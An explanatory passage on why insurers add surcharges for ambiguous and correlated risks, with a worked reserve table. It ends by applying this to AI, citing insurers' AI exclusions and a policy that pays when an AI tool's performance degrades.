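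For a single policy, the surcharge looks like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities for their own sake. If a factory's chance of a claim is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying, the same as if it knew the chance was 1%.

This changes when many policies share the same uncertainty. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that would each pay $1 million, and expects claims on 1% of them. It wants enough reserves to survive 99 years in 100, and its investors charge 10% a year to provide them.

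| What the insurer believes about the claim rate | Expected claims | Reserve needed above that | Yearly cost of the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | $100 million | $23 million | $2 million |
| 0% or 2% for all policies, equally likely | $100 million | $129 million | $13 million |
| 90% chance of 0% for all, 10% chance of 10% for all | $100 million | $938 million | $94 million |

Compared with the first case, the second justifies a surcharge of about 11% of expected claims, and the third about 90%. If each factory's risk were independently either 0% or 2%, the errors would cancel out and the reserve would return to $23 million. The surcharges in the surveys could therefore cover correlated losses or come from a dislike of ambiguity, depending on what the underwriters assumed about their other policies.

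Competition gives insurers another sound reason to charge more. If three insurers estimate the same new risk at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, the first will offer the lowest price and win the customer. If the true figure is 1%, that insurer loses money. An insurer that knows this will raise its price when estimates vary widely, without raising its own estimate of the risk.

### Insuring AI

AI combines the problems in the last two rows of the table. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, and there is little claims history to show how likely that is. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of business liability policy that would end coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released generative AI exclusions that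 insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

An exclusion is not evidence that the insurer expects heavy losses. An insurer could think that a shared fault has only a 1% chance of happening this year and still refuse to cover it, because it couldn't pay every customer at once. Insurers have long excluded war, an old and familiar risk, from ordinary policies for much the same reason.

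Other insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a customer-service chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time in the assessment but only 85% later, the business could claim for the resulting losses. The assessment gives the underwriters a measured baseline for that tool, which they would not have if they tried to price every harm AI might cause.
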